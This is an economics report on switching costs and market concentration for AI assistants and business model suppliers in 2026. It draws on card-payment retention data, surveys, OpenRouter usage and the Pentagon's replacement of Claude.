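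Apple has left some room for rivals. Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the app opens with Siri but lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reports that code in Apple's new software would let users switch to Claude in the same way, although such code doesn't always become a product.

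Apple and the European Commission disagree about how to give rival assistants the same access to Apple devices that Siri has, which goes beyond letting users open ChatGPT from Siri. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology platforms, requires Apple to open some features of its devices to competitors. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators want any outside assistant to be able to read messages, make purchases and control other apps from the day Siri AI launches. Apple proposed an intermediary program, phased in over 18 months, that would give rivals the same capabilities more safely. The Commission refused, and in June Apple announced that it would release Siri AI in the EU, but not on iPhones or iPads.

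Apple's security worry is reasonable, since an attacker who hijacks an agent with that much access can steal passwords and change files. But *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, a blogger's commentary, observes that Apple was still bringing Siri AI to EU Macs, which already give outside programs much freer access. The Commission says users should decide whether to take the risk. Both sides may be sincere, but a rule that protects users from careless rivals also reduces the competition Siri faces from good assistants.

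Defaults alone have not won many users so far. Few people in Zou's survey mainly used Copilot, even though it is built into Windows and Office, and ChatGPT outgrew its rivals without a phone or an office suite of its own. This evidence is less relevant to assistants that search a user's whole phone or mailbox, which have been widely available for only a few months.

### Can agents do the moving?

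Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that agents will remove much of this lock-in. Their theory separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of checking the result. They observe that people stay with a bank or a payroll provider mostly because moving records, redirecting payments and changing settings is a hassle. These tasks are complicated but easy to check, since a payment either went through or didn't. They write that "if the lock-in was merely the labor of migration, it evaporates," because as agents get cheaper, they can match up the two systems' data formats, test the connections, and run both systems in parallel until the new one is stable.

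They expect two sources of lock-in to survive. One is context that the customer can't export, such as a history of interactions that a provider has used to train a better model. The other is coordination, where a customer's attempt to switch fails because the people they deal with won't switch too.

The argument fits the table above fairly well. An agent could copy the scheduled tasks, rewrite the skills for a new model and fill in the delivery address. The user would still have to sign in and approve the permissions herself. If that took half an hour, the setup would cost her $10 instead of $60, and the total cost of moving would fall from $100 to $50. She would break even after 10 months rather than 20. But $40 of the remaining $50 is the time she spends reading drafts, which she can't hand over to the agent she is trying to evaluate. She can quickly check that a payment went through, but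 she needs a few weeks to find out whether the agent writes to her sister in the right tone.

A Gmail user who changes assistants has little need to coordinate with other people. Her colleagues receive the same emails from the same address and needn't know that she has switched. Coordination becomes an obstacle if she also wants to leave Gmail or Google Photos, because her contacts would need her new address and her family may keep its pictures in a shared album. This supports the earlier distinction between lock-in to an assistant and lock-in to the products around it.

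The argument is weakest where the obstacle is permission. However cheap labor becomes, Claude can't index an iPhone's messages if Apple won't allow it. Catalini and colleagues expect platforms to block outside agents, and think the outcome will depend on whether the law treats an agent as the user or as an automated program that a platform may turn away. One such conflict reached the courts in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that shopped on Amazon from inside customers' accounts.

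Agents that weaken lock-in elsewhere may strengthen their providers' position. A user whose agent compares every shop has less reason to stay loyal to one, but she depends on the agent to compare them fairly. Catalini and colleagues write that economic value goes to whoever controls the last screen the person sees. If that screen is her assistant's, the assistant's provider gains the power that the shops lose.

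A direct test of their prediction would have an agent move the contents of a year-old account with one assistant to an empty account with another, then count what transferred and what broke. Subscriber retention provides a rougher test. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports card data showing that the big providers kept between 20% and 45% of their subscribers for a year. Connectors and scheduled tasks were evidently not enough to keep most people paying. However, some of those who canceled may have kept using the free version with their accounts still connected. The data also run only to April 2026, before Siri AI came out and Google opened its daily digest to free users.

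## How hard is it for a business to change its AI supplier?

A business can switch its software from one AI model to another in minutes, but it may need months to get equally good results from the new model and approve it for confidential data. Usage data from 2025 and 2026 show that businesses adopt new models quickly, but much of this adoption comes from businesses switching between models from the same lab or starting new work, rather than leaving their supplier.

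### What a business has to move

Suppose an insurance company uses Claude to read claims. Its software sends each claim to the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program calls another, and gets back a summary and a suggested payout. The labs' APIs work in similar ways, so redirecting the calls to one of OpenAI's models may take a new address, a new access key and a few changed lines of code. Redirecting calls is easier still through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through a single API. A customer there only has to change the model's name, and can also name a second model to take over if the first fails.

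The next difficulty is everything the company has adjusted to suit Claude. Its engineers may have spent months writing prompts, for example so that the model flags a missing police report without rejecting the claim. Another model may follow the same prompts differently, so they have to test it on old claims whose correct outcome they know, a set of tests called an evaluation. If the company has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on its own examples, it can reuse the examples but has to pay for the training again. Agents add more work, because engineers have also written software that gives the agent its tools and handles its mistakes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy economist's study of how Chinese models affect the labs' position, includes prompt libraries and evaluations among the switching costs that protect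 American labs. But a good evaluation also makes it easier to leave, since the company can run it on any new model.

The last layer is data, access and approval. The claims stay in the company's own database, and connectors built on MCP can work with a new supplier's agent. But someone has to reset the permissions so that the agent can read the claims but not the payroll. The security team has to check how the new supplier stores data, and lawyers have to agree on who is liable for mistakes. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need a supplier they can audit and hold to a contract. Buying models through a cloud company can remove some of this work. By late 2025 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold access to Claude, so a Google cloud customer could switch between Claude and Gemini without adding a new cloud provider.

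Suppose the insurer pays $40,000 a month for Claude, and a rival would do the same work for $25,000. Adjusting and testing the prompts costs $45,000 in engineers' time, and the security and legal reviews cost $30,000. Switching therefore costs $75,000 and saves $15,000 a month, so the insurer breaks even after five months. If it has already approved the rival, it breaks even after three. Approving a second supplier in advance is therefore worth something even to a company that sends it almost no work. As with personal agents, the most careful customers pay the most to switch, since a less careful company could skip the tests and reviews.

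### Do businesses move when a better model appears?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on what businesses do. It combines usage figures from OpenRouter with records of which models each firm used on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of the traffic, and none had existed in February. Among suppliers, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% around midyear, and xAI gained a large share in late August with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model.

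A new model can reach first place without any customer changing supplier, so these figures are not necessarily evidence against lock-in. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as the use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and OpenAI's and Google's models were barely affected, because customers had upgraded without leaving Anthropic. Grok Code Fast 1 came from a different supplier, xAI, but usage of the other leading models continued on trend after its launch. Demirer and colleagues conclude that it expanded the market. xAI had subsidized the price and formed partnerships with coding apps, one of which offered the model free.

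Demand for Claude 3.7 stayed substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price with better test scores. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that models differ in ways that public tests miss. It could equally be that companies whose prompts worked well with the old model saw no reason to test them all again. If so, part of the difficulty of changing supplier comes from changing models at all, and a company faces the same difficulty when its current lab retires the model it uses.

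OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to change suppliers. Most are app developers, many of them at young companies, and nearly half of the recent traffic was for programming. They chose a service meant to make models interchangeable, and few are likely to need a year of security approvals. The turnover on OpenRouter therefore probably overstates how easily a bank or a hospital could change its supplier.

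### Several models, but mostly one

The firms in the Azure data are more established. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models put over 90% of their usage through one. A substantial minority gave at least 15% to a second.

Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. That explains the small share of work that goes to other models well, but it doesn't explain why the rest stays where it is. A firm may keep 90% of its work with one model because that model is best at its main task, because it has one large application and several small ones, or because moving the large application would cost too much. Only the last is lock-in, and all three look the same in the usage data. A firm that sends 5% of its work to a rival model may be better prepared to leave than it appears, since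 it already knows how the rival performs.

Firms' response to a better model is more informative. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure customers using each of the two most popular older models immediately fell steeply. Prompts and tests clearly did not keep many of them on a particular model. But the older models were also OpenAI's, as were all the widely used models on Azure in those years. A firm that used a large OpenAI model for hard questions and a small one for easy questions counts as using several models, though both came from the same lab. A firm that used one OpenAI model on Azure and bought Claude from Amazon counts as using only one, because Azure has no record of the Claude purchase. The data therefore show that firms readily change models, but are only weak evidence about whether they change labs.

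A survey by economists at Harvard and the consulting firm Charles River Associates gives a more optimistic picture. For *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) asked business leaders in May 2025 which AI tools their organizations used. Of the 281 who answered this question, 80% reported tools based on different underlying models, and 38% reported four or more. The share reporting different models was 91% in technology and 69% in manufacturing. Fewer organizations (47%) used more than one cloud provider, which fits the idea that data and infrastructure are harder to move than calls to a model.

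Asoni and colleagues see a deliberate effort to avoid lock-in. But their results are about which tools organizations use, and people have other reasons to use several. If the marketing department has ChatGPT and the engineers have Claude, the company has two suppliers, but each department may depend entirely on one. The sample is also weak. The survey went to a Harvard institute's mailing list, and only 0.5% of recipients responded. Those who did were probably more interested in AI than most managers. The paper discloses that one of its authors later joined an advisory council at Anthropic and that the other three have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on antitrust questions about AI.

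### The cost of not moving to open models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because the company that trained it has published its parameters. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some open-weight models are available from ten or more hosting companies, so a business that uses one of those models can change hosts without changing its prompts. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were roughly 90% cheaper than closed models with similar test scores.

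Even so, Taboga cites a study in which closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models performed about 90% as well, and by the study's estimate, moving work to them would save the world economy about $25 billion a year. Taboga takes this as evidence that customers pay extra for reliability and integration, and to avoid the cost of migrating.

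The $25 billion is better read as an upper limit on what lock-in costs these customers. It includes spending by customers who would choose a closed model again if starting fresh, perhaps because the last 10% of performance matters to them or because they want a supplier they can sue. Changing models on OpenRouter is technically easy, so such preferences probably explain more of the premium there than elsewhere.

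Customers with larger bills also have more reason to switch. At those average prices, a company that uses a billion tokens a month would save $1,630 a month by moving to an open model, which may not cover the engineers' time. A company that uses 100 billion would save $163,000 a month, and its prompts might take no longer to rewrite. Lindy, a startup that sells AI agents, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

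A lower price per token can also exaggerate the saving. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, cost 70% less per token than Claude Fable 5. But it used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on a standard set of tests, so running them cost only 57% less. It was also less than half as fast.

Taboga's newer figures from OpenRouter show a large shift toward other suppliers in 2026.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, trillion tokens | Share of the four labs |
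|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share fell by almost two thirds in six months, yet their usage nearly tripled. Some customers left, as Lindy did, but the labs gained more work than they lost, and most of the growth went to other suppliers. The shares also count every token equally, whatever its price. At average 2025 prices, the four labs would still have received roughly 70% of spending in that last week. These figures cover one marketplace where customers can switch easily, so they are better evidence of where such customers send new work than of what large companies have done.

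Investors seem to have expected most of the American labs' customers to stay. Taboga compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, but in 2025 chip companies lost the most, with Nvidia down 17%. After Kimi K3, shares in two rival Chinese labs fell furthest, Zhipu AI by 35% and MiniMax by 17%, while contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Taboga argues that the Chinese labs were more exposed because they sold little besides a good model, whereas the American labs also had large customer bases, their own applications and the trust of business buyers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a war and a general fall in chip stocks affected the same few days in July, and the contracts trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges.

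In Klemperer's model, a firm with locked-in customers eventually charges them more. The labs have not done this openly. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. But the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, so anyone who stayed with an old model at a constant price got an increasingly bad deal.

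### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to remove Claude, an unusually well-documented case of a large organization changing its AI supplier. Anthropic had won a $200 million defense contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified networks. The department then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out.

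People who worked with these systems expected a replacement to take much longer. Users inside the department told Capacity that fully replacing Claude could take up to 18 months, mostly to retrain tools, rebuild integrations and retest the systems that relied on it. In The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs a defense contractor, said that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. He also expected a substantial cost and a loss of productivity. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on it would take much longer.

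On May 1, the department signed agreements with seven other companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven, the military's main system for analyzing intelligence and finding targets, had switched months earlier.

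Complex integrations delayed the remaining 10% past the deadline at the end of August, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting. Several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. By October 12, about seven and a half months after Hegseth's decision, the Pentagon had confirmed that it had stopped using Claude.

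That was six weeks late, but the switch took less than half as long as the most pessimistic insiders had predicted. People who would have to do the work may generally overestimate switching costs, and a customer who believes their estimates will stay even when leaving would be worthwhile. Still, few businesses could move this fast. The order came from the president, several rivals wanted the work, and the department controls its own security approvals. Palantir, which makes Maven, could also change the model inside its software while soldiers kept using the same program.

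None of these accounts gives a total cost in dollars, and the people describing the results are not neutral. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed this mainly to what the department's internal AI platform lacked (an API, a way to build agents and access to email) rather than to which lab had trained the model.

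Michael also said it was a mistake to have depended on a single model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's other customers already had reason to agree, because in June 2026 the company had disabled its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government placed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). On July 1, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to restore them. A business that had already tested a second supplier could redirect its calls there for those two and a half weeks, but any other business would have had to start testing during the interruption.

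## Do users stay, and is the market concentrating?

Most Americans who start paying for an AI assistant stop within a year, and some of them move to a rival when it releases a better model. Yet ChatGPT remains the main assistant for more than half of American users. Switching costs can therefore explain only part of the market's concentration.

### What card payments show

The best evidence on paying customers comes from card records. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 billion credit and debit card payments by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. The researchers used the description attached to each payment to identify charges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Someone who buys groceries with one card and subscriptions with another could look like a person who never pays for AI, so the researchers counted only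 months in which a consumer made at least 20 payments, which left 82 million people (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of the four labs. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, so about five in six of those who paid were OpenAI customers. Anthropic's share had tripled since January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and those earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely as those earning under $50,000. Nearly all paying consumers had basic plans that cost $30 a month or less.

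Two banks found that similar shares of their own customers pay for AI subscriptions. Bank of America reported about 3% of households in February (Michigan Public, 2026), and PNC Bank reported about 2% (CBS News, *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*). Their growth figures differ widely. Bank of America found about 10% more paying households than a year earlier, and PNC found about 155% more.

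Card records leave out free users and people whose employers pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 115 million American adults use AI chatbots, while Faisal estimates that 2.9% of consumers is roughly 6 million people. The card study therefore covers about one user in twenty. It may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's and Google's app stores. That could partly explain why a quarter of the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey had a personal paid plan, although people who answer online surveys are probably also keener on AI than most.

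Fiserv, a payments company, supplied the data. One of the researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, and he and another researcher are unpaid members of its advisory council. Nordqvist reports that the consultant says Fiserv did not direct the study.

### How long subscribers stay

The annual retention of 20% to 45% mentioned earlier comes from this study. OpenAI kept the largest share of its subscribers and Google the smallest. The table combines Faisal's figures for the first six months with one-year figures from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026).

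| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% |

Netflix and Spotify each kept around 70% of their subscribers for a year. Lisa also compares the labs with companies that sell software to businesses, which typically keep 91% of their revenue from year to year. That comparison is less useful, because a business may be unable to cancel mid-contract.

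OpenAI lost 23% of its new subscribers in the first month, but only about 3% of the remaining ones per month in the second half of the year. Lock-in that grows with use could produce this pattern, but so could casual subscribers leaving first, even if nobody becomes more attached. For example, if half of new subscribers want ChatGPT for a single project and cancel at a rate of 40% a month, while the other half cancel at 3%, then 21.5% of them leave in the first month. After six months, nearly all the casual subscribers have gone, and the overall rate is down to about 5%.

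YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* gives much higher figures than the card data, in which OpenAI kept 55% of its subscribers for six months. YipitData, a market research firm, tracks subscriptions through the emailed receipts of a panel of Americans. Among people who were paying for ChatGPT on December 31, 2025, 80.4% of the 40,857 who paid only for ChatGPT still had an active subscription on June 30, 2026, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who also paid for Claude.

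Most of this gap comes from when each count begins. Egan and colleagues follow people from their first payment, so their figure includes everyone who quits after a month. YipitData starts with whoever is subscribed on a given day, and many of those people have already been paying for a long time. In the card data, 55% of OpenAI's new subscribers lasted six months and 45% lasted twelve. A person who had stayed for six months therefore had about an 82% chance of staying for another six, close to YipitData's 80.4%.

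The match is probably partly coincidence. YipitData's panel also includes some new subscribers, who should lower its figure. But YipitData counts people who subscribed directly as active for up to 400 days unless it detects a cancellation, and it warns that it may miss some, which would raise the figure. The panel also has a somewhat higher share of men and of people with upper-middle incomes than the country as a whole.

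Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, which uses a different set of card data, is also more favorable to OpenAI than the Harvard-led study. It found that 89% of ChatGPT's paying customers were still paying after one quarter and 74% after three. The results may differ because it covers an earlier period, when ChatGPT had fewer good rivals, or because it uses a looser rule for who counts as still paying. None of the sources suggests that an established ChatGPT subscriber is likely to leave in any given month.

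### Where the people who cancel go

Someone who cancels ChatGPT Plus but keeps using the free version faces no switching cost. A 45% retention rate therefore shows that many people decide the paid plan isn't worth the price, but it doesn't show that they could easily move to Claude.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a reason to expect many cancellations of this kind. They offered people money to go without AI chatbots for a month, and in March 2026 the median person would have accepted $11.40. The mean was $124.50 because a minority valued chatbots very highly. If the typical person would accept $11.40 to give up every chatbot for a month, she will not pay $20 a month for a better version of one.

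YipitData's figures for people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude come closer to measuring movement between labs. Six months later, about two thirds still had both, 24.7% had only Claude, 5.0% had only ChatGPT, and about 3% had neither. These people had already set up Claude and learned how it works, so they had done most of the work of switching. They may also have been unhappy with ChatGPT before they subscribed to Claude, which is why YipitData cautions that Claude did not necessarily cause them to leave.

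New models also attract customers from other labs. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people switching to it from another provider or resubscribing rose by about 25% that month and was still up 23% the month after. These are relative increases, so if 2% of a group would switch or return in an ordinary month, 2.5% would in a month with a release. Most subscribers stay with their provider even when a rival has just released something better. Similarly, many businesses on OpenRouter responded to new models by upgrading within the same lab.

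Egan and colleagues found that people who pay for AI often subscribe to more than one lab at a time, but that this has become less common as each lab's product has added capabilities. Someone who once paid for one assistant to write code and another to search the web can now do both with either.

The decline is ambiguous evidence about lock-in. It suggests that people see the products as substitutes, which makes them more willing to switch for a better price. But a person who drops her second subscription also becomes less familiar with that product, and may need more time to relearn it if her remaining assistant gets worse.

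### How interchangeable are the assistants?

Egan and colleagues built a model of demand to measure this. They had to separate two reasons why a consumer might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude. She might like AI in general, so that she values each of them highly, or each product might make the other more useful. Their approach extends one that the economist Matthew Gentzkow developed in 2007 to study print and online newspapers. In a simplified form, the value of having both products is

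value of both = value of ChatGPT alone + value of Claude alone + interaction.

The interaction is positive if the products work better together and negative if they do the same job. For example, a consumer might value ChatGPT at $30 a month and Claude at $28, but both together at only $40. The interaction is then −$18. If each costs $20, she buys only ChatGPT, because adding Claude would give her just $10 more in value. But if ChatGPT raised its price to $23, she would gain $7 a month from ChatGPT and $8 from Claude, and would switch if moving were free.

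Following the same people for years helps to tell the two reasons apart. Someone who pays for ChatGPT in some months and Claude in others, but seldom for both at once, probably likes AI in general and treats the two as substitutes. Egan and colleagues found that this was common. The correlation between a person's taste for OpenAI's products and their taste for Anthropic's was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. People differed much more in how much they wanted AI than in which company's AI they wanted.

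The model also implies that consumers are very sensitive to price. If the price rises by 10%, demand falls by about 46%. Under a textbook formula, a firm in this position maximizes its profit with a margin of 1/4.6, or about 22% of the price. On a $20 subscription, that is $4.35 above the cost of serving the customer. If demand fell by only 20% for the same increase, the best margin would be $10.

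A smaller survey suggests the same pattern, though less strongly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. 43.5% said they would keep their plan, about a fifth said they would move to a competitor, and the rest said they would downgrade or stop using AI tools. This implies a fall of about 2.3% in paying users for each 1% increase in price, half the sensitivity in the card study. People are often bad at predicting how they will respond to a price rise, but it would be surprising if both studies were wrong about the general pattern.

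Egan and colleagues conclude that labs will have little power to raise prices unless one reaches a quality the others can't match. Their data end before GPT-6 and the Claude 5 models came out, so their results cover a period in which the leading products became more alike, and are weaker evidence of what would happen if the products diverged again.

### One assistant or several?

Surveys cover the free users whom card records miss. In a survey published in March 2026, Awan and colleagues collected 388 responses, but only 170 people fully reported which assistants they used. Those 170 had used an average of 2.8 assistants in the previous six months, and more than half had used three or more. The respondents were not typical users, since 28% of those who described their work were developers and nearly 80% used AI daily.

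In the survey, 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, as did 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. These numbers are too small to estimate how often people switch, but they fit the idea that people try ChatGPT first and find the alternatives later.

Zou, who works for the AI marketing company Profound, used the online panel Prolific to recruit a larger and broader sample of 1,999 people who had all used an assistant in the past month. Zou asked them which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task: finding information, work or study, coding, creative projects, personal advice and companionship. Zou weighted the answers so that the sample matched the estimated age and education of American AI users.

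The 43% who rely on different assistants for different tasks are those who named at least two in their answers. The other 57% used one assistant for everything. The share using different assistants was highest among people who mainly used Claude (51%) and lowest among those who mainly used Gemini (38%). The next table shows how many people used each assistant in the past month and how many mainly use it. The last column divides the second number by the first.

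| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main users as a share of all its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Gemini reached almost as many people as ChatGPT, but fewer than half as many used it as their main assistant. Most Americans who use assistants could therefore switch to another they already know, but most of them prefer not to.

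### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms. With Zou's shares for the main assistant, including Perplexity at 0.5% and DeepSeek at 0.6%, it comes to

58.2² + 25.4² + 7.0² + 4.1² + 1.8² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.5² ≈ 4,100.

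ChatGPT alone contributes almost 3,400 points to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. This market's index is more than twice that, about what it would be if two and a half firms split the market equally.

The threshold is used to judge mergers, and a company that passes it by attracting customers has broken no rule. The result also depends heavily on how share is defined. Zou's respondents had used about 2.9 assistants on average in the past month. If each of those assistants counts equally, ChatGPT has a 29% share and the index falls to about 1,960. This calculation gives an assistant that someone opened once the same weight as one they use every day.

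| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in the past month, US, June 2026 | 29% | 26% | 12% | about 1,960 |
| Main assistant for coding, US, June 2026 | 39% | 15% | 33% | 2,800 to 3,000 |
| Monthly users, worldwide, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,000 to 3,100 |
| Main assistant overall, US, June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | about 4,100 |
| Web and app sessions, worldwide, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | over 6,500 |

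Even the lowest figure is above 1,800. But none of these measures includes what people pay, which affects whether a lab can afford to train its next model. They also leave out the AI answers at the top of search results, which compete with assistants for simple questions. Including Google's AI answers would lower ChatGPT's share and raise Google's.

### Is ChatGPT losing its lead?

The worldwide user shares in the table come from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. They drew attention in June because ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time, as Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reported. ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million.

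These counts imply a total of about 2.4 billion, but someone who uses three assistants is counted three times. ChatGPT can therefore lose share without losing users. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67%. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026, since ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing.

ChatGPT's users also spend more time with it. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) gives monthly averages of 215 minutes per user for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. If those averages apply to everyone in the user counts, ChatGPT has about 71% of the time spent with the three assistants. Together, the three had 89% of all time spent in assistant apps, according to 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026).

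The most recent figures are hard to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) counts website and app visits together and finds that no rival reached 10% in September. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) puts Gemini at about 25% of web visits in the fall and Claude at 11.7% in October. Both use Similarweb data. They probably differ because many people open ChatGPT's app several times a day, which web visits do not capture. Smaller rivals are also hard to measure. Early in the year, Fortune (2026) reported an app market share of 15.2% for Grok, while Sensor Tower put it below 5% in May.

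The direction of change is clearer than the exact levels. Claude's share of worldwide web visits rose from under 2% to 11.7% in a year, while ChatGPT's share was about two thirds at the start of 2026 and has fallen since. Claude and Gemini both gained sessions over the past year. On most measures, the market became less concentrated in the first half of 2026, with ChatGPT still large but no longer dominant. This trend may not continue, because ChatGPT's sessions started rising again in July after a flat year, and Gemini's share of web visits has slipped from its mid-year peak.

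### Do switching costs explain the concentration?

Switching costs don't seem to be the main cause of ChatGPT's lead. If they were, ChatGPT should do much better among existing users than among new ones. But it added about 300 million weekly users between February and November, which International Business Times calls the largest absolute gain of any assistant. Some of them may have been returning users, but most probably had no ChatGPT history to lose by choosing a rival.

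The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT came first and people know its name. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) found that most consumers default to ChatGPT when given a choice. Among the ChatGPT users whom Awan and colleagues surveyed, 72% said it was their first assistant. This group rated it 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that a first assistant sets people's expectations. The gap could also arise because people who preferred another assistant from the start were never likely to rate ChatGPT highly. Only 39 of the people surveyed had started with another assistant, so the comparison relies on a small sample.

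A first-mover advantage of this kind can turn into lock-in as users who chose ChatGPT for its name build up chats and routines there. A rival with a better product can overcome a famous name by advertising, but users with high switching costs may stay even when they know the rival is better.

Distribution has mostly helped the challengers. Google promotes Gemini through Android, Gmail and Search, and the app grew from roughly 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to more than 1 billion in August 2026. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), a study of app-store revenue, contrasts this strategy with ChatGPT's reliance on its early start, scale and continuous innovation. The study found that both strategies were working, with no sign of a single winner. Distribution is better at getting people to try an assistant than at getting them to rely on it. Meta can show its assistant to everyone who uses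 WhatsApp or Instagram, but only 3% of past-month Meta AI users in Zou's survey used it as their main assistant.

The data loop, in which a lab trains on users' conversations to improve its model, is harder to judge. Egan and colleagues note that consumer subscriptions may matter especially for this loop, because labs generally don't train on business customers' data. But if the loop were very strong, ChatGPT should have pulled away from its rivals by now. Instead, the card study describes the leading models as converging, and Awan and colleagues found nearly identical satisfaction with Claude (3.80), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78).

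The loop may still work within particular tasks. Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding in Zou's survey but for only 7% of users overall, so Anthropic may learn more about coding from its users than its overall share suggests. A simpler explanation is also possible, that Anthropic built a good coding model and programmers adopted it.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Training costs are the strongest reason to expect concentration to last. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. If training a model costs F and serving each user costs c, one lab can serve N users for F + cN. Two labs that split the same users spend 2F + cN, because each has to train its own model. Under these assumptions, each additional lab adds another F to the total cost without serving any more users.

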